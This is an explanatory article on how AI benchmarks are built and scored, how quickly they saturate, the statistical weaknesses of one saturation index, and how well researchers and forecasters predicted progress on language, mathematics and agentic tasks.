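# Benchmark saturation and whether progress on AI benchmarks is gradual or sudden

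## What is a benchmark, and when is it saturated?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks test skills such as recognising objects in photographs, answering science questions, solving mathematical problems and repairing software, and many claims about how fast AI is improving rely on them. Scores on a new benchmark start low and climb until the best models all score about the same, near the top of the scale, often within a year or two. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated, although they use the word in at least three different senses. They also disagree about whether scores and the abilities of AI systems improve gradually or in jumps, partly because they plot different quantities on the axes of their graphs.

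### The parts of a benchmark

GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One item (a single question or task) describes two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and for the shorter-lived of these two the uncertainty is a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts. Only 10⁻⁴ is larger, so it is the option in the answer key.

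*GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, shows how a benchmark score is produced. The tester sends the model a question and tells it to reason step by step and give the letter of its answer in a set phrase. A short program then searches for that phrase and compares the letter with the answer key. The metric is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. The 198 questions form the test set, which developers are supposed to keep out of their training data. The protocol is everything else the tester decides, including the wording of the prompt, whether worked examples come first, which tools the model may use, and how many attempts count.

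A coding benchmark has the same parts in a different form. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the original problem report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. Tests that the model isn't shown serve as the answer key. Some fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and are there to check that the change hasn't broken the rest of the program. The model gets the point only if every test passes, so a nearly correct repair gets no credit.

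The protocol is easy to overlook, but it can change a score by ten points. When Anthropic released a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the reported score on GPQA Diamond was 65%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, tested the same model sixteen times and got an average of 55%. It attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not tell which ones, because testers often don't report the prompt or the temperature (how much chance enters into the model's choice of words). Harder benchmarks require more decisions about the protocol. For FrontierMath, whose problems typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* specifies a budget of a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), a tool for running Python code, and an answer in the form of a small program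 that must finish within 30 seconds.

### Floor, ceiling and sampling error

The usable range of benchmark scores is narrower than 0 to 100%. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing yields 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which is less than a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A few models have scored below 25%. Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat, because answers in the wrong format get no points.

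The ceiling is usually below 100%, because benchmarks contain mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had fourteen experts re-examine 5,700 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all its questions contain errors. Some questions have the wrong option marked as correct, some have two right options, and some refer to a missing equation. In their sample of virology questions, 57% were faulty. A model that knew everything would lose most of the points on faulty questions and score about 94% on the whole test. On a benchmark with a few more mistakes, the practical maximum is 90%.

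Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, describe a common life cycle in which scores level off around 90–95%, researchers blame the remaining errors on faulty questions, and everybody moves on to a harder benchmark. They tested this explanation by cleaning samples of fifteen older benchmarks. Faulty questions were plentiful, and for most of the benchmarks they accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. One school math problem, for example, starts from 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key gives 2. The remaining failures were real mistakes by the models. Most of the models tested in January 2025 got a question wrong about somebody who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", because they took "it" to be the pen rather than the coffee. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic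 Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) describes such mistakes as increasingly hard to find, though GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one trick question from an old school-mathematics benchmark.

Nobody knows a benchmark's exact ceiling. Epoch AI once estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about one in twenty FrontierMath problems had errors, but its June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. For GPQA, one of the benchmark's creators, in a post on an NYU site, estimates the ceiling of the full collection at about 74%, the rate at which experts agreed with the question writers. A model can score above the ceiling if the mistakes are predictable, just as a reader can usually tell what a writer meant despite a typing error. Above the ceiling, a rising score increasingly reflects skill at guessing what the question writer had in mind. The Diamond subset leaves out the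 most doubtful questions, and the top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, suggests that few of the remaining questions are impossible to get right.

A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people under particular conditions, and it need not lie near either end of the scale. On the full GPQA, specialists scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question on average. Artificial Analysis prints both figures beside the Diamond subset. This makes the models look somewhat better than they should, because the creators picked the Diamond questions partly because specialists had answered them correctly.

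Then there is chance. The 198 questions stand in for all the questions of that kind that somebody might have written, and another 198 would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual formula. For a score *s* (as a fraction) on *n* independent right-or-wrong items, the standard error is

√( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

and 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score give a 95% confidence interval. A score of 95% on 198 items has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, hence a margin of about three points each way. On 5,000 items the margin shrinks to 0.6 points.

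Questions about the same passage of text are not independent, which widens the margin of error. On one reading benchmark, Miller found the correct standard error to be three times the naive one. Comparing two models question by question narrows the margin, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual method for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. For a score of 99% on 198 questions, for example, that method gives an interval that runs past 100%. Leaderboards often show no margins, and readers take small gaps too seriously. In *evalci* (2026), a re-analysis of one public comparison found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

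### Three meanings of "saturated"

Some people call a benchmark saturated once models match the human baseline. Others wait until scores approach the ceiling. Still others use the term when its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

GPQA Diamond now meets every criterion for saturation. The best scores are far above the specialists' 65% and within a few points of 100%. In the table that Vals AI published in September 2026, the top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a spread of one and a half questions. By the formula above, with each score treated separately, the first 24 models are statistically indistinguishable from the leader. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

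Often, though, the three do not occur together. A model can match people and still have much room to improve. OpenAI's o1 scored 73%, already above the specialists' figure, but 87 models now score higher in the same table, spread over more than twenty points. Epoch AI points out that for some tasks, such as making a numerical program run faster, there is no reason to stop counting when a model equals the best human programmer. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had stuck at 91%, with a gain of 0.1 points in 2022. It also reports that on a test of questions about images, the best system had reached 84.3%, above a human baseline of about 80% but short of the nineties.

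A benchmark can still distinguish between models that score near the ceiling if it has enough items. By the simple formula, two models at 95% and 97% are indistinguishable on 198 items but clearly different on 5,000. The best models can also cluster together well below the ceiling, at 40% for example.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful definition for tracking progress. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are near the ceiling and statistically indistinguishable, and it builds a numerical index on this definition. The definition doesn't use human baselines, because these are often missing or inconsistent and because models can still differ after passing them. Saturation is relative to frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date. A benchmark can therefore be saturated and still rank weaker models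 well, as GPQA Diamond does.

If the top models have similar scores that are well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. A new method can then raise scores again, as happened with reasoning models, which are language models that developers train, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), to work through a problem at length before answering. Stagnation can also occur because the test set is too small to show differences between models, or because researchers lose interest.

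To tell the two states apart, one has to know the ceiling. In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. If the ceiling is 100%, that looks like a slowdown with plenty of room left. OpenAI then had engineers examine 138 of the tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Some tests, for instance, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. If no model could pass any of the flawed tasks, the ceiling would be near 84%, and a score of 81% would be close to saturation. This ceiling is uncertain, however, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of material it had seen in training.

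### Gradual or sudden along which axis?

A graph of benchmark scores may have any of three quantities on its horizontal axis, and the same progress can look quite different on each.

Calendar time is the most familiar axis. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 curves of record scores on image and language benchmarks by shape. They found that 460 rose more or less continuously, 378 flattened out early, and 241 stayed low before rising sharply. Neither gradual nor sudden progress was rare, at least in that period. Recent progress on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, was faster than most. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though these two scores don't show whether the rise came in one leap or many small steps.

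Other graphs have scale on the horizontal axis, which may be training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or model size (the number of adjustable values in the model). The argument over emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, is about graphs of this kind. Still other graphs follow one model through the steps of its training run.

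The same progress can look gradual or sudden depending on whether scores are plotted against training compute or time. Suppose a score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Plotted against compute, on a scale where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, this is a straight line. But if developers increase compute tenfold one year and a hundredfold the next, the score rises by 10 points and then by 20, and the second year looks like a breakthrough. Conversely, a score might jump from 20% to 60% while compute only triples. If the industry takes two years to triple compute and releases new models every few months, the public sees a steady climb.

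A model may learn a particular skill within a short stretch of training, but outsiders normally see only the finished model. A benchmark score that averages over many skills can also rise smoothly even if the model learned each one abruptly, because it learned them at different times. Whatever the horizontal axis, a score with a floor and a ceiling tends to follow an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle, when the underlying ability grows evenly.

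It also matters whether a departure from the trend is a single jump or a lasting change of rate. For example, a measure without a ceiling might have been rising by 10 points a year. In a jump, one new model scores 30 points above the trend, which is three years of progress, and the measure then goes back to gaining 10 points a year. In an acceleration, no single model stands out, but the measure starts gaining 20 points a year. After three years, both paths are 30 points above the old trend. A forecaster who mistook the acceleration for a jump would have the right number at that point, but would then fall short by another 10 points each year. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to telling the two apart, because models often reach the ceiling before the paths have had time to separate.

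## How quickly do benchmarks saturate, and what predicts it?

In 2022, Ott and colleagues mapped 3,765 benchmarks covering 947 tasks in image and language processing. They tracked the record score on each benchmark from 2008 to mid-2021, using results that the website Papers With Code had collected from published papers. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets first used in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined.

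Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 record curves from 654 of these benchmarks into three groups: steady, early-flattening and late-rising. Each curve had at least five entries over at least a year, and a neural network grouped them by similarity. They concluded that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation and that bursts of progress are hard to foresee.

Ott and colleagues stretched all the curves to the same length before grouping them, so a curve that flattened early did so relative to its own history, which might have lasted two years or ten. They also excluded any benchmark that models mastered in under a year or in fewer than five steps, which removed the fastest cases. They rescaled the scores so that each curve ended at 1, which makes a benchmark stuck at 60% look the same as one stuck at 99%. They recognize that a flat curve could mean that methods had stopped improving, researchers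 had lost interest, or scores had reached the ceiling.

They also estimated, from a sample of 365 papers, that the website was missing about two thirds of all record-setting results. Missing results can make a gradual climb look like a jump, so the late-rising group may be too large.

### Sixty benchmarks and an index

Akhtar and colleagues studied which properties of a benchmark are associated with saturation. They collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports on new models that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. They added two more from a search of highly cited papers, then others of kinds that were still scarce in the sample, such as multilingual benchmarks. The final 60 ranged in age from one month to nine and a half years.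 This procedure favours benchmarks that developers still report, so those that everyone abandoned after they saturated were unlikely to be included.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the gap that chance could produce. Let *s*₁ and *s*₅ be the two scores as fractions, and *n* the number of items. The calculation has four steps:

*n*eff = *n*^α, with α = 0.5 by default

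SE = √( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁) / *n*eff + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅) / *n*eff )

*R* = ( *s*₁ − *s*₅ ) / SE

index = exp( −*R*² )

The index is near 1 when the five best models have similar scores and near 0 when their scores are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 very low, values from 0.01 low, from 0.3 moderate, from 0.7 high and from 0.9 very high.

The exponent α is unusual. With α = 1, the second line would be the textbook standard error of a difference between two scores, but Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5, which treats a benchmark of 1,000 items as if it had about 32. They did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full numbers the largest ones would have had tiny standard errors and therefore very low indices.

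Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 1,000 items. With α = 0.5, the standard error is 7.2 percentage points, so the two-point gap is 0.28 standard errors and the index is 0.93, or very high saturation. With α = 1, the standard error is 1.3 points, so the same gap is 1.56 standard errors and the index is 0.09, or low saturation. In both cases, the gap is below the 1.96 standard errors needed to separate the two models in an ordinary 95% test.

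Akhtar and colleagues tested how much the exponent matters. Changing it from 0.5 to 1 left the ranking of the benchmarks largely unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band. They report that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring band, though the moves are often larger in the five cases they describe in detail. The table below gives their figures and adds a last column that applies the same formula with α = 1.

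| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly renewed) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

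### How many are really saturated?

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. This "nearly half" figure is the study's best-known result, but it depends heavily on the exponent α. Setting α = 1 lowers every index, so the count could only fall.

However, α = 1 isn't the correct setting either, because it can give a low index when the top models are equally good. If five equally good models had independent errors, chance alone would typically put the first about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the fifth. The index would then be about 0.07, which counts as low saturation. The default setting has the opposite fault. It can rate a large benchmark as saturated when the models clearly differ. For a benchmark of about 120 items, the 0.7 threshold roughly agrees with an ordinary 95% test, but on larger benchmarks, increasingly significant differences still count as saturation. With 10,000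 items, scores of 92% and 90% give an index of 0.78, even though they are five standard errors apart, which is too far to attribute to chance.

There is a case for a wide margin on large benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues don't make. Leaderboards combine results from testers who use different prompts and settings, and the effects of those differences don't shrink as the number of items grows. A two-point gap on 10,000 items may be statistically significant and still reflect the prompt rather than the model. But a square root allows for this only crudely. With the default exponent, even the 11.4-point gap between the first and fifth models on Humanity's Last Exam fails the 95% test that Akhtar and colleagues propose.

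The formula also assumes that the two models' errors are independent, although both models answer the same questions. In the example with 1,000 items, the better model gets 80 wrong and the other gets 100 wrong. If they both miss 60 of the same questions, the comparison depends on the 20 that only the better model missed and the 40 that only the other missed. The gap is then 2.6 standard errors, enough to distinguish the models. The index therefore overstates saturation when models share many of their mistakes.

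A more serious problem is how Akhtar and colleagues define the ceiling. A saturated benchmark should have scores near its ceiling, but they set the ceiling at the best observed score, so the top model is always at it. The index therefore measures only whether the other four models score close to the top one. For the same gap between scores, the index is slightly higher near the middle of the scale, where sampling error is largest. On 1,000 items, scores of 51% and 49% give an index of 0.98, while 92% and 90% give 0.93.

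LiveBench, for example, had the highest index of the five cases in the table when its best models scored about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, yet LiveBench is one of the 29 benchmarks that meet the 0.7 threshold. For GPQA Diamond, they list a best score of 87.7% and a fifth-best of 82.9%, which gives an index of 0.88 for 198 questions, or 0.80 for the 564 questions they report. The benchmark counted as highly saturated either way, but the top score has since risen to 96.3%.

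Fitting a curve to past scores doesn't solve this problem. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected results for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and estimated that GPQA Diamond would level off at 92%. Newer models have passed that too. Krakauer tests for saturation by checking whether the spread of scores among models from the same period approaches zero, which needs no exponent or ceiling. But a few poor models can keep the spread wide after the best ones have converged.

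The 29 benchmarks include some that were nearly exhausted, some where progress had paused, and perhaps some large ones where a stricter test could still separate the top models. The study supports the claim that leading models now score about the same on many of the benchmarks developers report, but it doesn't show that nearly half of those benchmarks have been solved.

### Which benchmarks last longer?

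Akhtar and colleagues started with six hypotheses about which benchmarks saturate faster: those that are public, English-only, partly or wholly machine-written, closed-ended (such as multiple choice), older and more popular, or built from templates. Twenty-three researchers recorded these and other properties for every benchmark. The team then compared groups of benchmarks and fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant.

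In the regression, a benchmark's age and number of items had the most consistent effects. The model accounts for 88% of the variation in the index across the same 60 benchmarks used to estimate it. With so many properties and so few benchmarks, a close fit is easy to get and is little evidence of how well the model would predict the index for a new benchmark.

The link between age and saturation is much weaker in the direct comparison than the regression suggests. The share of benchmarks with high or very high saturation rose with age from 42.9% to 54.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. If 60 benchmarks were split into two equal groups, the gap between their shares would have a standard error of about 13 points, so a 12-point rise could easily be chance. The true effect could also be much larger.

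Why older benchmarks are more saturated is even less certain. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers repeatedly optimise their models against a fixed target until the differences between models disappear. In a slide summary from June 2026, they state that cumulative exposure "drives convergence", but they acknowledge in the paper that the analysis doesn't identify the cause. A simpler possibility is that people who wrote benchmarks in 2018 aimed them at the models of 2018, so old benchmarks tend to be easy by current standards. The regression includes no measure of difficulty, so age would then predict saturation even if no developer had optimised a model for the benchmark.

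**Number of items.** Larger benchmarks had lower indices, partly because the number of items is part of the formula. If the top scores are 92% and 90%, the index is 0.98 with 100 items, 0.93 with 1,000, 0.78 with 10,000 and 0.46 with 100,000. More items do make it easier to tell models apart, but this follows from the standard error and doesn't require survey evidence. It is unclear how much of the association remains beyond the effect of the formula.

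**Private test sets.** Akhtar and colleagues found similar levels of saturation in public and private benchmarks, and advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if all 29 saturated benchmarks had been public, a standard exact test on the counts would give a p-value of 0.11, which is not significant. Comparing the index values themselves has more statistical power than counting, but four benchmarks are too few to detect a moderate benefit, so whether private ones last longer remains an open question. Secrecy can only protect against contamination (the presence of test items in training data), because a model that has really become better at the task will score higher on secret questions too.

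There is no sign that asking models to write out their answers greatly extends a benchmark's life, and the evidence for this finding is stronger. The sample contains 28 closed-ended and 31 open-ended benchmarks of similar age, and their indices didn't differ noticeably. Groups of this size would probably have revealed a difference of 30 or 40 percentage points in the share of saturated benchmarks, but not a difference of 10.

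Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger (33 months old on average, compared with 49), so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of age. Saturation did not differ significantly between benchmarks built from templates and the others (*p* = 0.10, with 14 benchmarks in the smaller group). More frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but this association was no longer significant once the regression controlled for age.

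Having experts write or select the items is the only design choice that Akhtar and colleagues credit with protecting benchmarks against saturation. However, they also say that benchmark age distorts the comparison between expert-curated benchmarks and others, and they leave it out of their slides on what does and doesn't prevent saturation. Expert curation doesn't guarantee protection, since they list both Math-500 and GPQA Diamond as expert-curated.

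Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from expert-written items. In their model, an item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, because those models all get much easier items right and much harder ones wrong. As models improve, the useful items are increasingly the hardest ones, which require scarce and expensive specialists to write. But Esposito and Zhang assume the link between expertise and difficulty without testing it, and their evidence that such specialists are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour.

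A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* cites GPQA as a case where careful construction may have delayed saturation. GPQA was costly to make because experts tried to answer one another's questions to check how hard they were for outsiders. When OpenAI released o1, some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were completely saturated, but GPQA was not. It is saturated now. It is hard to say whether the experts' care or the difficulty of the questions caused the delay, though the distinction may not matter much to a benchmark designer.

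### Months or years?

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation at a single point in time, so their data can't show when a benchmark became saturated. The 60 benchmarks were on average a little under four years old, and nearly half had a high saturation index. If the index is accurate, a typical benchmark can distinguish between the leading models for a few years. This is only a rough estimate, because the old benchmarks were in use mostly when models were weaker, and the selection left out many benchmarks that quickly fell out of use.

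Recent accounts suggest shorter times to saturation. Esposito and Zhang mention that models exceeded human performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within eighteen months of its release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations meant to stay difficult for years as "saturated in months", and reports a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam. At that rate, even without acceleration, scores would rise through most of an ordinary benchmark's range in about three years.

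*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) selected its questions about Taiwan so that a group of models fixed on 24 August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, the public leaderboard listed 108 models, including newer frontier systems. Twenty-two scored above the intended range, eight of them above 85%, and the best reached 91.6%. The paper calls this a half-life of six weeks, which sounds more dramatic than it is, because 57 of the 79 models outside the range scored below it. Most of the misses therefore came from weak models rather than rapid progress. The lowest score was 0, and 66 points separated the best and worst models that answered in the required format. Within two months, the questions had become too easy for a few of the strongest models but remained useful for nearly all the others.

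## Do precisely defined tasks fall one after another?

Precisely defined tasks have mostly fallen one after another on the best-known tests of language, science and mathematics. The table below lists seven benchmarks from oldest to newest. It gives the best score on each at release and a later score that left little room for improvement, except for Humanity's Last Exam, where the later score is the best so far. Scores from before 2026 come from the benchmarks' creators and the models' developers.

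| Benchmark | Release | Best score at release | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | 88.4, June 2019 | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | 90.3, January 2021 | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 92%, September 2024 | 4 years |
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | 95%, September 2024 | 3½ years |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | 92%, November 2025 | 2 years |
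| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% | 94%, September 2026 | 22 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | 74% with tools, November 2026 | not near 100% after 22 months |

GLUE is a collection of nine tests of English, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People scored 87.1 on it, and the model XLNet beat that score after 14 months. By then, researchers had published a harder successor, SuperGLUE, on which people scored 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa beat that score in January 2021. Nobody established a ceiling for either collection, so the later score for each is the one that passed the human score.

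The lifespans don't shrink steadily. MMLU and MATH, from the middle of the period, lasted much longer than GLUE. But GLUE's best score rose by only 18 points before the benchmark was saturated, while FrontierMath's rose by more than 90 in 22 months. Points on different tests aren't directly comparable, so this is only weak evidence that progress has become faster.

MMLU's last few points came slowly. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, two and a half years after the benchmark's release, and another year and a half passed before o1 reached 92%, close to the test's ceiling of about 94%.

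MATH consists of 12,500 problems from school competitions. Its creators, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, extrapolated from the trend of scores against model size that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (adjustable values) to reach 40%. They concluded that researchers would probably need new algorithms. Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. It had been trained on a large collection of mathematical text, and it worked through each problem many times and gave the most common answer. The creators were right that size alone wouldn't be enough, but the other improvements came much sooner than readers of their calculation might have expected.

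The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In June 2026, Epoch AI revised the benchmark to address its many errors. If many of those errors were wrong answers in the key, no model could have reached 94% on the old version, so some of the 54-point rise may come from the repairs.

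The best model in the original Humanity's Last Exam paper scored 8% without tools. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, so the two scores aren't fully comparable. There is less room for improvement than the remaining 26 points suggest. FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answer to 29% of them. The benchmark's makers have since issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test, along with GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

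### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked published AI researchers when AI will be able to do particular tasks. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 tasks, and the group reported the year by which the typical respondent thought AI had a 50% chance of being able to do each one.

Some of these dates were far too late. The researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, which GPT-4 could do in 2023. They expected it to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90.

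Other predicted dates were too early. Researchers expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by about 2019, and robots to fold laundry as well as people by about 2022. Neither happened on time. Angry Birds has a score that anyone can check, but it attracted a small academic competition rather than the resources of a large laboratory.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and again in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. The forecast for the broadest milestone, machines that outperform people at every task without help, moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then dropped to 2047 in 2023. On narrower tasks, the 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, mentions AI agents that had already done much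 larger jobs, writing a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), though not perfectly.

Progress in mathematics surprised researchers most. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate, although formal validation could take several years.

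Overall, the researchers underestimated progress on text, code and mathematics, and overestimated it on some physical and visual tasks. The 2016 list is useful evidence because they chose the tasks years before anyone knew which would prove easy. The Putnam competition fell decades earlier than they predicted, while progress on Angry Birds lagged behind their forecast, so the list doesn't support the idea that defined tasks fall in a predictable order.

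### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters had cash incentives to be accurate. The table compares their median forecasts for June 2022 with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
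| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes (recognising altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters' largest error by far was on MATH. They expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even these numbers surprisingly high. Minerva reached the level they expected for 2025 just before the first deadline, less than a year into the four-year forecast.

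Progress on the fourth benchmark was slower than forecast. In that test, an attacker changes the pixels of a small image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the model still has to name the object. The task is precisely defined, a program can grade it, and researchers had been working on it for years, but in 2024 the record was still 74%.

Judging by all four benchmarks, the forecasters seem mainly to have failed to foresee what language models would do. If Steinhardt had chosen only the two language-model benchmarks, they would have seemed to miss rapid progress uniformly.

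### Forecasts for 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon any model would have on software tasks at the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

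METR then estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

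METR was running out of hard tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had just expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger set as nearly saturated. New tasks are expensive because METR pays specialists to do them for comparison. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

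In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Taken at face value, this result means the January forecast of 24 hours was very good and the March guess was much too high.

But the change of tasks makes that verdict doubtful. The estimates also depend on how long METR thinks each task takes a person. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 27 hours, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours. Even the upper end is well below 100 hours, so with a few weeks of the year left, the March guess looks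 too high for public models. The range is too wide to show whether the 24-hour forecast was accurate or lucky.

Todd scored a wider set of predictions in October 2026. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts, made in August 2025 for a forecasting panel, were mostly above the average:

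| Measure | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |

Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach only three hours by the end of 2026, so Todd's forecast of six hours looked about right in October.

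Todd gives two reasons for the misses. The first was choosing numbers halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, because it was unclear whether the faster progress would last. The second was treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has doubled from 2% to 4% will next double to 8% and then to 16%, at least until it nears the middle of the range.

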